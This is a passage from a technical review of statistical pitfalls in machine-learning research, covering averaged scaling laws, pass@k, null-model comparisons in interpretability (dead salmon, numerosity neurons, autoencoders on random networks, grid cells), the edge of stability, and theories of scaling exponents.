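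The format of the questions can change how predictable a benchmark looks. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats for the MMLU exam questions. When models had to choose a letter, scale explained 28% of the variation in their loss on the answers. When they had to continue the text with the answer itself, scale explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell from 82.0% to 57.7%. The third format lists the options and scores the letter together with the full text of the answer. With it, scale explained 61% of the variation and the best accuracy was 81.3%. The two-stage method also worked well with this format, including on models from other developers, so its poor results elsewhere may partly be due to the question format.

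### Averages that hide differences

A benchmark score or a loss is an average over different kinds of material, and the average can closely fit a simple law that none of its parts follow. Suppose two kinds of text both start with a loss of 1, and that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 on one and −0.10 on the other. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the losses are 0.79 and 0.63. On logarithmic axes, the slope of their average is −0.074 over the first tenfold increase and −0.073 over the second, a difference too small for any experiment to distinguish from a straight line. A researcher who saw only the average would report an exponent that applies to neither kind of text, and would miss that one loss is now 26% higher than the other.

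Held and colleagues propose measuring such gaps directly. If two losses are both power laws in compute F, their ratio is one too:

G(F) = γF^Δβ

Here γ is the initial ratio and Δβ is the difference between the two exponents. When the baseline is in the denominator, a negative Δβ means the other group is catching up.

They trained 255 models on three text collections with compute budgets of 10^18 to 10^20 operations. On MMLU, the gaps between subjects mostly closed. In models trained on one collection, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and engineering questions and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on humanities questions. Among varieties of English, the gap with American English narrowed for Canadian text but widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan text as compute grew, although loss fell on all of them. In models trained on another collection, the gaps for Nigerian and Singaporean text began within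 a percentage point of each other, but at 10^20 operations they were about 5% and 2%. Across ten varieties, models improved faster on those with more English-speaking internet users, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84.

The ratio can also mislead, because its formula leaves out the irreducible loss. Suppose two kinds of text have irreducible losses of 1.0 and 0.9, and a model's loss exceeds both by the same amount. As that excess falls from 1 to 0.1, the losses fall from 2.0 and 1.9 to 1.1 and 1.0, and the gap grows from 5% to 10%. One group appears to fall behind, although the model has learned equally well from both. Some of the widening gaps between varieties of English could arise this way, though the correlation with the number of speakers suggests that the amount of training text also matters.

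### Power laws from repeated attempts

Averaging can also create a power law from quantities that don't individually follow one. The metric pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of a language model's k attempts passes the tests. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of pass@k falls approximately as a power of k.

The failure rate on a single problem instead falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than any power law. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, which is close to e^(−qk) when q is small. With q = 0.1, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is about 1 in 38,000.

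Now suppose that a benchmark has many problems, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − q)^k over all values of q:

∫₀¹ (1 − q)^k dq = 1/(k + 1)

After 99 attempts, 1% of the problems are still unsolved, and after 999 attempts, 0.1%. For a large number of attempts k, the unsolved share follows a power law with an exponent of 1, although the chance that any individual problem is still unsolved falls exponentially. This happens because the easy problems are solved early and the ones that remain are increasingly hard.

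The exponent depends on how many very hard problems there are. If the density of success rates near zero is c·q^(b−1), the unsolved share for large k is approximately

∫₀^∞ c·q^(b−1)·e^(−qk) dq = c·Γ(b)/k^b

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for any given b. The exponent b is therefore a property of the mixture of problems and the model's success rates on them, and choosing different problems would change it. When few problems remain unsolved, the negative logarithm of pass@k is almost equal to the unsolved share, so it follows the same power law.

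This could explain why Krajewski and colleagues found a steeper line for models trained with more compute, since a better model should have a near-zero success rate on fewer problems. They leave open whether a mixture of difficulties explains their result, but others could test this by estimating the success rate on each problem from many attempts and calculating the curve from those rates. The mixture also implies that the power law must eventually end on any finite benchmark. If the hardest problem has a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the unsolved share will start to fall exponentially after several thousand attempts. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the share will level off instead.

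## Comparisons with random and shuffled networks

A pattern that holds when the metric changes may still appear in every network of the same design, trained or not. To check for this, researchers run the same analysis on a null model, a version of the network that lacks the claimed structure, and see whether the pattern still appears. If the claim is that training taught a network to recognise sentiment, for example, the null model can be the same network with random parameters.

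### Ranking a trained network among random copies

The test needs a single number, T, that measures how strongly the pattern appears. The researcher calculates T for the trained network, makes B random copies, repeats the whole analysis on each copy and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies with T at least as large)/(B + 1)

Suppose a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activity of one layer, correctly identifies the sentiment of 74% of film reviews. The researcher makes 99 copies of the network with random parameters and trains a probe on each, and three of these probes reach 74% or more. The p-value is (1 + 3)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. If none had reached 74%, it would be 0.01, the lowest possible value with 99 copies. The 1 added to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the probe's accuracy, the trained network would be equally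 likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first 1% of the time.

Twenty copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, but testing many layers separately takes more. With 99 copies, a researcher who tests 12 layers and multiplies each p-value by 12, to allow for the look-elsewhere effect, can't get below 0.12. It is better to compare the trained network's highest score across all 12 layers with the highest score from each copy. Each copy then has as many chances of a high score as the trained network.

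The meaning of the result depends on what the null model keeps.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | The architecture and the inputs | Everything the network learned |
| Random parameters except the embeddings | Also the learned embeddings | What the later layers learned |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the frequency of each label | The link between the network's activity and the labels |
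| Rotated representation | Distances and angles between the inputs' representations | The roles of individual neurons |
| Early checkpoint (parameters saved partway through training) | The architecture, the starting state and early learning | Later learning |

A random rotation mixes the activity of all the neurons in a layer, so it can test a claim about single neurons but not a linear probe, which can learn to undo the rotation. Shuffled labels show whether a probe has only memorised its examples. They don't show that the network learned anything, because a probe on a random network would often do better than one trained on shuffled labels too.

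### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of neural networks has similar problems. In its simplest example, a copy of the language model BERT with random parameters processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and several components of its activity correlated with the reviews' sentiment at the 5% level. These correlations are individually weak, and a standard correction for multiple tests should remove them.

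In the second example, which is harder to dismiss as a statistical slip, probes on every layer of the trained BERT identified sentiment much better than guessing. But when the null was 100 random copies of BERT, no layer did significantly better than the same layer in the copies. The advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, so the test may have missed a real effect of training. Even so, most of the apparently large effect came from comparing the probes with guessing.

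*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may all do so. Suppose a network can produce an answer by either of two pathways. Removing one pathway doesn't change the answer, and an account that mentions only the first fits the behaviour as well as one that mentions only the second. Mlodozeniec and Frei found a similar problem with scaling curves, and the proposed remedy, reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, is also similar. More targeted experiments on the network can then narrow the set.

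### Neurons that seem to respond to number

Nasr and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and then showed it images of 1 to 30 dots. They reported that 9.6% of the 37,632 neurons in its last convolutional layer were selective for number, with response curves like those of neurons in monkeys. A neuron counted as selective if its response varied significantly with the number of dots (p below 0.01) and showed no significant effect of the dots' appearance, either alone or in combination with number.

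Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same analysis to the same network with random parameters. They found that 12.8% of the neurons were selective, and that their response curves again resembled those of monkey neurons. Training on photographs therefore can't have produced the selectivity.

They also increased the number of images. The original study had used seven for each combination of number and style, or 336 in all. With 20 per combination, the share of selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. The share fell just as rapidly in the untrained network.

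Zhang and Wu blame the small sample for the original result, but ordinary false positives can't account for all of it. If the neurons responded to nothing, only about 1% would pass the first condition. The other conditions are probably the main problem. A neuron passes them when the test fails to detect an effect of appearance, and a test on few images often misses real effects. With more images, the test detects even slight effects, so fewer neurons count as selective.

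But neurons can meet the criterion even with a large sample. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained specifically to count dots, 68.4% of neurons were selective, and about 60% still were with 100 images per combination. The network's counting was still fragile, with accuracy falling from 95.6% to 64.2% on images in which the dots varied 50% more in size.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

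A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct the activity of one layer of a larger network, using only a few of its many internal units, called latents, at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept in the larger network. There can be tens of thousands of latents, so a language model usually describes them. It reads passages that activate a latent, writes an explanation, and then uses the explanation to judge whether the marked words in other passages activate that latent. If its judgements are accurate, the latent gets a high interpretability score.

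Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. One version replaced every table of parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings. In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest model. This fits earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, in which the scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones.

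In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so that a token no longer had a consistent representation. The scores fell almost to chance. A high score therefore requires some consistent structure, which a random network can also have.

The latents from trained and random networks were different in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks it tended to stay low, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is very easy to explain, so it can get as high a standard score as a latent for a concept that the network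 had to learn. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something of value in trained networks, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of value there.

### Whether different models converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common model of reality, even when one model is trained on images and another on text. To test this, researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions, then measure whether the two models arrange the items similarly.

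*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models would look more alike by chance. The first is that their layers are wider. CKA, a popular similarity measure, adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. Each covariance is slightly off zero by chance, and wider layers have more of them. For unrelated layers with d neurons, compared on n items, CKA's chance level grows roughly as d/n, and d was up to eight times n in this research.

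The second reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers compare all pairs of layers and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They used the same shuffle for every layer, found the best pair again and repeated this many times. If c is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

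(observed score − c)/(1 − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. Suppose two small models score 0.40 and their shuffles give a c of 0.30, while two large models score 0.50 with a c of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the large models, which seemed more alike, are actually less so.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 pictures and captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size. A second measure is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width of the layers, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. The models increasingly matched in which items are close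 together, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, whereas the neighbour measure is local and uses only which items are neighbours. The paper added a global measure that does not compare distances. It found each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. After the same calibration, this overlap also generally increased with capability.

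The result is less independent of the local one than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. If two models agree on nearest neighbours, their trees will therefore share many links, even if their overall arrangements differ.

You and colleagues also required the models to agree on distances, by multiplying each shared link by exp(−|difference in log distance|/τ). As τ got smaller, agreement became weaker and the trend with capability flatter. With τ = 0.01, a 10% difference in distance reduces a link's weight to less than 0.0001, and a 1% difference reduces it to 0.37. Weak agreement at such strict settings shows that the distances are not nearly identical, and few people would have expected them to be. The claim that holds up in both papers is that more capable models agree better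 about which items belong near each other.

### The grid-cell dispute

Grid cells are neurons in mammals' brains that fire when the animal is at any point of a regular hexagonal lattice covering its surroundings. They seem to help with path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported that recurrent networks whose activity can't be negative develop hexagonal grid cells when trained to path integrate. If so, the task itself would explain why brains have grid cells.

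Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to path integrate. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network needed only one neuron with a high enough grid score to be counted as having them.

The grids depended on how the network had to report its position. They appeared when each output neuron's target activity had a peak at one place and a ring of inhibition around it, but not when the target had a peak without the ring or when the network gave coordinates. The exact shape of the target also mattered. According to Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, earlier papers had described it as a difference of two Gaussian curves of equal height, but the code used a different function that the papers never mentioned. Networks trained on the published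 function did not form grids. With a more general version of the published function, one run out of 1,086 beat the scores from the function in the code, and two runs that differed from that run only in their random starting state did poorly.

Unreported choices like this enlarge the search without the reader knowing. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete varied four types of network, four activation functions, three optimizers and five types of target, which allow 240 combinations even before counting target widths and random starting states. A researcher who already knows what grid cells look like can keep trying combinations until a network produces them. If the paper describes only the successful design, the pattern looks like a consequence of the task.

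Both sides used random noise as a null model. The usual choice is a smoothed map of random values with the low values cut off, because such a map is blotchy and sometimes gets a good grid score. Sorscher and colleagues had criticised an earlier model because they could not distinguish its hexagonal patterns from this kind of noise. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that most networks trained on the Gaussian-based targets did no better than noise either. The networks trained on the function in the code did much better, so their grids are real. The dispute is about whether path integration or the choice of target produced them.

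The defenders replied in 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), they took the criticism to be about hidden fine-tuning and argued that their theory already accounted for the results. They also showed that grids appeared reliably with targets 11 to 13 centimetres wide. This is compatible with the critics' finding that grids often disappeared when they tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that fine-tuning had never been their main point. The defenders' own work had shown that simple networks with no information about movement also form grids when trained on these targets, so path integration can't be necessary for grids to form.

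Dorrell and Whittington (2026) reviewed the field in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They consider fine-tuning "clearly not fatal", since the brain could use the right settings. They think the choice of target is a more serious problem, because real neurons that encode places fit a plain Gaussian better than a peak with an inhibitory ring. But they don't conclude that path integration is irrelevant. Brains have groups of grid cells with the same lattice shifted to different positions. Models that optimise only the coding of position don't produce such groups, but models that also path integrate can. Damage to grid cells also impairs path integration in animals, and this evidence doesn't depend on any trained network.

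The number of grid-like neurons found also depends on the threshold for the grid score. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* reports 58 in one network at a threshold of 0.3 and 542 at 0.1. Across ten random starting states, the stricter threshold gave an average of 30, with a standard deviation of 19. Such counts are hard to interpret unless the same threshold has been applied to noise.

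### When a match with the null is not a refutation

A random network preserves much of the structure in its input. Heap and colleagues show this by supposing that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment, and D packs them into fewer dimensions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active, but in different directions, so an autoencoder may still find them. In small experiments, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser. The interpretable latents an autoencoder finds in a random network may therefore reflect real structure in the text.

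For the same reason, it would not be absurd to find number-selective neurons in an untrained network. Zhang and Wu treat them as a sign of a flawed analysis, yet they also cite experiments in which chicks distinguished quantities without training. Some response to number could come from a network's architecture, as it might come from the innate wiring of a chick's brain. The result for the untrained network refutes the claim that learning to recognise objects produced the selectivity. The larger sample provides stronger evidence against selectivity of any origin.

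Finding the same pattern in many unrelated networks is similarly ambiguous. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks and took this as support for the idea that grids are an effective code in general. But grid-like neurons would also appear in many networks if the criterion were easy to meet. Only a comparison with noise or untrained networks can separate the two explanations.

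When the null model has real structure, the useful quantity is how much the trained network adds to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that identified parts of speech from BERT's activity. All the layers contained this information, but only the middle ones had significantly more of it than random copies, because the tokens themselves already provide much of it.

In another example, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activity as it read their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and at the last layer the difference was about 25 times the spread among copies with random layers. Training improved the model's representation of geography, but by much less than a comparison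 with guessing would suggest.

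## Theory and controlled experiments that explain a number

Comparisons with random and shuffled networks can show that training produced a pattern, but not why a measured number has the value it does. Explaining the value requires a mechanism that lets researchers calculate it, and experiments in which changing the mechanism changes the number by the calculated amount. Researchers have both for 2/η, the value at which curvature settles in some networks, where η is the learning rate. They have proposed several mechanisms for the exponents of scaling laws but have done far fewer experiments of this kind.

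### Why gradient descent has a curvature limit

The simplest loss to analyse is ½λx², a bowl with its lowest point at zero and curvature λ. Its slope at x is λx. A step of gradient descent subtracts η times the slope, so the new position is

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step of gradient descent in a quadratic bowl multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. The distance to the bottom shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19 the factor is −0.9, so each step jumps to the other side of the bowl but lands closer to the bottom. At 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance is about 117 times what it was at the start.

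A bowl in many dimensions has a separate curvature along each of its main axes, and the same calculation applies to each. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, therefore determines whether the steps stay stable. In a neural network, the sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

### Networks that train at the limit

A network's loss is not a simple bowl, so this calculation doesn't show that its sharpness will end up near 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that it usually does. They used full-batch gradient descent, which calculates each step from the whole training set. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 small photographs. Its step size was 0.01, so 2/η was 200. The sharpness rose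 to 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, a little further each time. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump.

On a true bowl, the swings would have kept growing. In the network, the loss soon started falling again, though unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They found it with eleven network designs and two loss functions, and in a small language model.

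After a network had settled at a sharpness of 200, they cut the step size η from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000 of training. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. This is much stronger evidence than a close match at one step size, because if the match at 200 were a coincidence, there would be no reason to expect 300 after the cut.

The limit, 2/η, was also known in advance. It comes from standard optimization theory, and earlier researchers had noticed final sharpness values near it and conjectured that training would approach it. Cohen and colleagues therefore did not need to search for a formula or fit a constant.

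The calculation gives the limit but doesn't explain why the sharpness rises towards it, and Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know why. The rise is smaller in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with a small enough step size the sharpness never reaches the limit. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls again near the end of training. In standard image networks the sharpness can rise a great deal, in one case from about 6 to 2,228 when the steps were small enough to avoid the limit. Staying below the limit throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, while training with a step size of 0.16 took 329.

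### Other optimizers and the later theory

The same calculation gives different limits for other optimizers. Cohen and colleagues derived a limit of (2 + 2β)/η for standard momentum and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov momentum, where β is the momentum weight. At β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, these limits are 380 and 136, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. In each setting they tested, the sharpness rose to the calculated value and levelled off.

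*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2022) reports that for Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, the limit is 38/η with the customary momentum of 0.9. This limit applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each parameter. The 38 follows from the momentum formula, which gives 3.8/η at this momentum. Adam gives each new gradient a weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to a step size ten times smaller, so its limit is ten times higher.

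The rule is less exact when training uses small random batches, as nearly all practical training does. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness then doesn't always settle at a fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) multiplies the step size by a correction that depends on the optimizer and the batch size.

Even the corrected rule fails for some optimizers. *The Road Taken* (2026) divides the measured sharpness by the predicted limit, so the ratio should be 1. For AdaGrad, an older optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, the ratio was 1.42 at a step size of 0.01 and 21 at 0.1. The formula is supposed to account for step size, yet the error changes with it, so the theory clearly lacks something for this optimizer.

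Later work has mostly studied why training doesn't diverge at the limit. Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, trace this to a feedback that arises because a network's curvature, unlike that of a simple bowl, varies from place to place. Swings of size u raise the average loss by about ½λu², so gradient descent can lower the loss by moving to where λ is smaller. Larger swings strengthen this push, and once the sharpness drops below the limit, the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves for a class of simpler losses that gradient descent can converge while the sharpness stays very close to 2/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same limit by analysing pairs of successive positions instead of single ones.

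### Exponents from the dimension of the data

Scaling exponents are harder to explain because there is no equivalent of η that experimenters can adjust. An early attempt links them to the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which examples vary. Photographs of a face may each have a million pixels, but if only the angle and the lighting change, the set has an intrinsic dimension of two.

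Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that a network divides the space of examples into small regions and approximates the answer within each one. The exponent then follows in four steps:

1. A network with N parameters can handle about N regions. In d dimensions, the width s of each region is proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Networks with ReLU neurons are made of flat pieces. A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s².
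3. Squared-error loss squares this miss, which gives s⁴. Cross-entropy, measured above its floor, behaves the same way.
4. The loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), and the exponent α is 4/d.

Ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by a factor of 3.2 when d = 8 (exponent 0.5) and by a factor of 1.26 when d = 40 (exponent 0.1).

The prediction is useful only if someone can measure d without using the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan recorded the activity of a trained network's last hidden layer for thousands of examples and found the two nearest neighbours of each. In d dimensions, a fraction μ^(−d) of examples have a second neighbour more than μ times as far away as the first. For μ = 2, that fraction is a quarter in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten.

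They tested the theory on student networks that learned to imitate a random teacher network. They varied the dimension by giving the teacher between 2 and 19 inputs, and 4/α stayed close to the measured dimension d. Two further experiments tested the reasoning behind the formula. The first changed the penalty from the square of the error to other powers p, which should change the exponent α to 2p/d, and it did. The second added the outputs of two teachers that used separate inputs, one with three and one with six. A student can learn the two parts separately, so the harder part should set the exponent. The measured dimension was about the sum of the two teachers' dimensions, but 4/α matched the larger dimension alone, as predicted.

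### Where the dimension fails to predict the exponent

The formula also matched a simple image classifier, but not language models. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a small GPT-2 model. The theory allows this mismatch, because the exponent can exceed 4/d when the task has structure that a network can exploit. But a dimension of 90 then requires only that the exponent be at least 0.044, and nearly every exponent reported for language models meets that condition.

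The theory applies to the loss above its floor, but 0.076 comes from a fit without a floor. The Chinchilla fit includes one, and using its exponent of about 0.34 makes the mismatch worse. It implies a dimension of 12, which is much further from 90 than 53 is.

The measured dimension also depended on which activations Sharma and Kaplan used. Those from the first attention layer gave 50 to 80, a range that includes 53, while those from the tokens of a single passage gave about 7. They noted the first-layer match but did not use it, because the argument applies to the layer that makes the prediction. If they had chosen the layer after seeing the measurements, they could have reported a success.

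Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, found that the prediction fails in a much simpler case. They trained networks with one hidden layer to calculate y = x². With one input (d = 1), the predicted exponent is 4. The exponent for ReLU networks started at 4 but soon fell to 1 as the networks got wider. For networks with SiLU neurons, a smooth relative of ReLU, it was 1 throughout.

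Liu and Tegmark explain the exponent of 1 by averaging. They found that small groups of neurons could each approximate the parabola alone, and called these groups lottery tickets because a network finds them by luck. A wider network contains more of these groups, and averaging n independent estimates divides their squared error by n, so the loss falls in proportion to 1/width. To test this, they compared each network's loss with the loss they would expect from combining two networks of half the width. At widths of 20 and 40 the losses were about equal, which suggests that the extra width only added more estimates to average. At a width of 2, the network's loss was much lower than the loss expected from combining two half-width networks.

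They then extended the idea to language models. The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to width² × depth, and developers usually increase depth in proportion to width, so width grows as N^(1/3). A loss proportional to 1/width would therefore fall as N^(−1/3), close to the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Liu and Tegmark already knew that number and wrote that the agreement might be pure coincidence. A note on their paper now calls its theory questionable but says that the experimental results stand.

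### Power laws from data that have none

Many other theories trace the exponent to power laws in the data. Suppose a network learns the most common patterns first, and the k-th most common pattern occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−a). Once the network has learned n patterns, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to n^(−a), so the exponent of the loss comes from the data. Word frequencies follow a power law, which makes this explanation plausible for language.

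Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data contain none. They made a random graph of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links, so each point had about 13 neighbours on average. A walker moved from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and two-layer transformers learned to predict its next position. Neither the links nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still followed a power law closely, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data.

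A power law in the amount of data needs no special structure. Estimating each step's probability by counting gives an average squared error proportional to 1/D after D observations, because random errors average out, so the exponent is 1. The transformers' exponent of 0.75 means they improved more slowly than simple counting would.

Adding a power law to the graph by giving a few points very many links made little difference, though it slightly worsened the fit for model size. The size of the graph mattered more. With 1,000 points and 5,000 links, the exponents were 0.67 for model size and 0.68 for data. The exponents therefore can't be constants of random walks in general.

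Barkeshli and colleagues also simplified language in stages, training the same kind of two-layer network on web text, on text generated by small transformers, and on text in which each token depends only on the one before it. The table lists each text's entropy, or unpredictability, beside the exponents.

| Training text | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
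|---|---|---|---|
| Each token depends only on the previous one | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for model size halves as the text gets more complex, though nearly all of the drop happens at the first step. The exponent for data changes much less. The structure of the data therefore affects exponents, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of the text is responsible, because each step changes many at once.

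The random-graph results refute the claim that a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They don't show that word frequencies are irrelevant to language models, since a power law in the loss can have more than one cause. Barkeshli and colleagues add that power laws might still develop in a network's internal activity. They also found that the fitted exponents depended on the range of runs included, and that the random-graph results required careful tuning. They suspect that perfect tuning at every size might remove the power law for model size, because small networks often fail to learn things they could represent.

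### One third from the softmax function

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exponent from the network's output rather than its data. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To give one token a probability near 1, the model has to make that token's score much larger than the others.

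Suppose that a model already ranks the tokens correctly and only needs to increase the overall scale β of its scores. It is still unsure when the two best tokens nearly tie, within a gap of about 1/β. If very small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones, the share of such cases is proportional to 1/β, and so is the excess loss L. The slope of 1/β is −1/β², and gradient descent changes β at a rate proportional to the slope:

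dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², so β³ ∝ τ and L ∝ 1/β ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The derivation has no constant that could be adjusted to give 0.3 or 0.4. It holds only in a middle period, when β is large but still well below the scale needed to fit the data.

Liu and colleagues first checked this in a single-layer network that learned to imitate another. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the correct probabilities were spread over many options, but followed a power law with an exponent near 1/3 when they were concentrated on a few. Adding layers to the network or power laws to the data didn't change the exponent. They then measured the loss of Pythia language models at many points in training, fitted a loss floor for each model, and again found exponents very close to 1/3. The OLMo models gave similar results.

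Hoffmann and colleagues had already reported an exponent of 0.28 for data in 2022, and a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and colleagues had found exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, so the theory explains these results after the fact. The Pythia fits are better evidence because Liu and colleagues made them to test the theory. But nobody registered the prediction in advance, and the floor was a free parameter that could have shifted the exponents. In the earlier worked example, an error of 0.05 to 0.1 in the floor was enough to change an exponent of 0.30 to 0.36 or 0.23.

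Choosing which exponents to count is also a problem. Liu and colleagues say their law concerns τ, not the amount of data, and use this to explain why Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.28 instead of 0.33. The same distinction could explain why Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.36 to 0.51 for web text. But if exponents for data don't have to equal 1/3, those close to 1/3 only weakly support the law.

Part of the mechanism is also unexplained. In the Pythia models, the scores grew at about the predicted rate and then stopped, while the loss kept falling along the same power law. Liu and colleagues think the parameters were by then changing direction instead of growing. They saw this in their small network when they added a penalty on large weights, but their equation for β doesn't cover it.

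### Loss curves that coincide

All these theories predict a slope, and a slope is easy to match. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compare whole loss curves instead. They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters on images and on chess games, choosing a compute-optimal training length for each size. They then rescaled every curve in two ways. Time became the fraction x of training completed, and the loss became

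ℓ(x) = (loss at x − floor)/(final loss − floor)

The rescaled curves nearly coincided across model sizes, which Qiu and colleagues call scaling collapse. Rescaling makes every curve end at 1, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree before that.

To judge how close the agreement was, they also trained each model from several random starting states. With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves of different models varied about as much as repeated runs of one model. With a learning rate that fell to zero, they varied less than repeated runs did, for up to the last half of training. This can happen because a run that ends with a slightly low loss usually had a slightly low loss shortly before the end too. Dividing by the run's own final loss cancels this shared random variation, and little new variation accumulates while the learning rate is low.

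A short calculation shows where the collapse comes from. Suppose that the excess loss of a model with p parameters after t tokens is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), in suitable units. At the compute-optimal training length, the first term is ν/μ times the second. Writing r for ν/μ, the rescaled curve is

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

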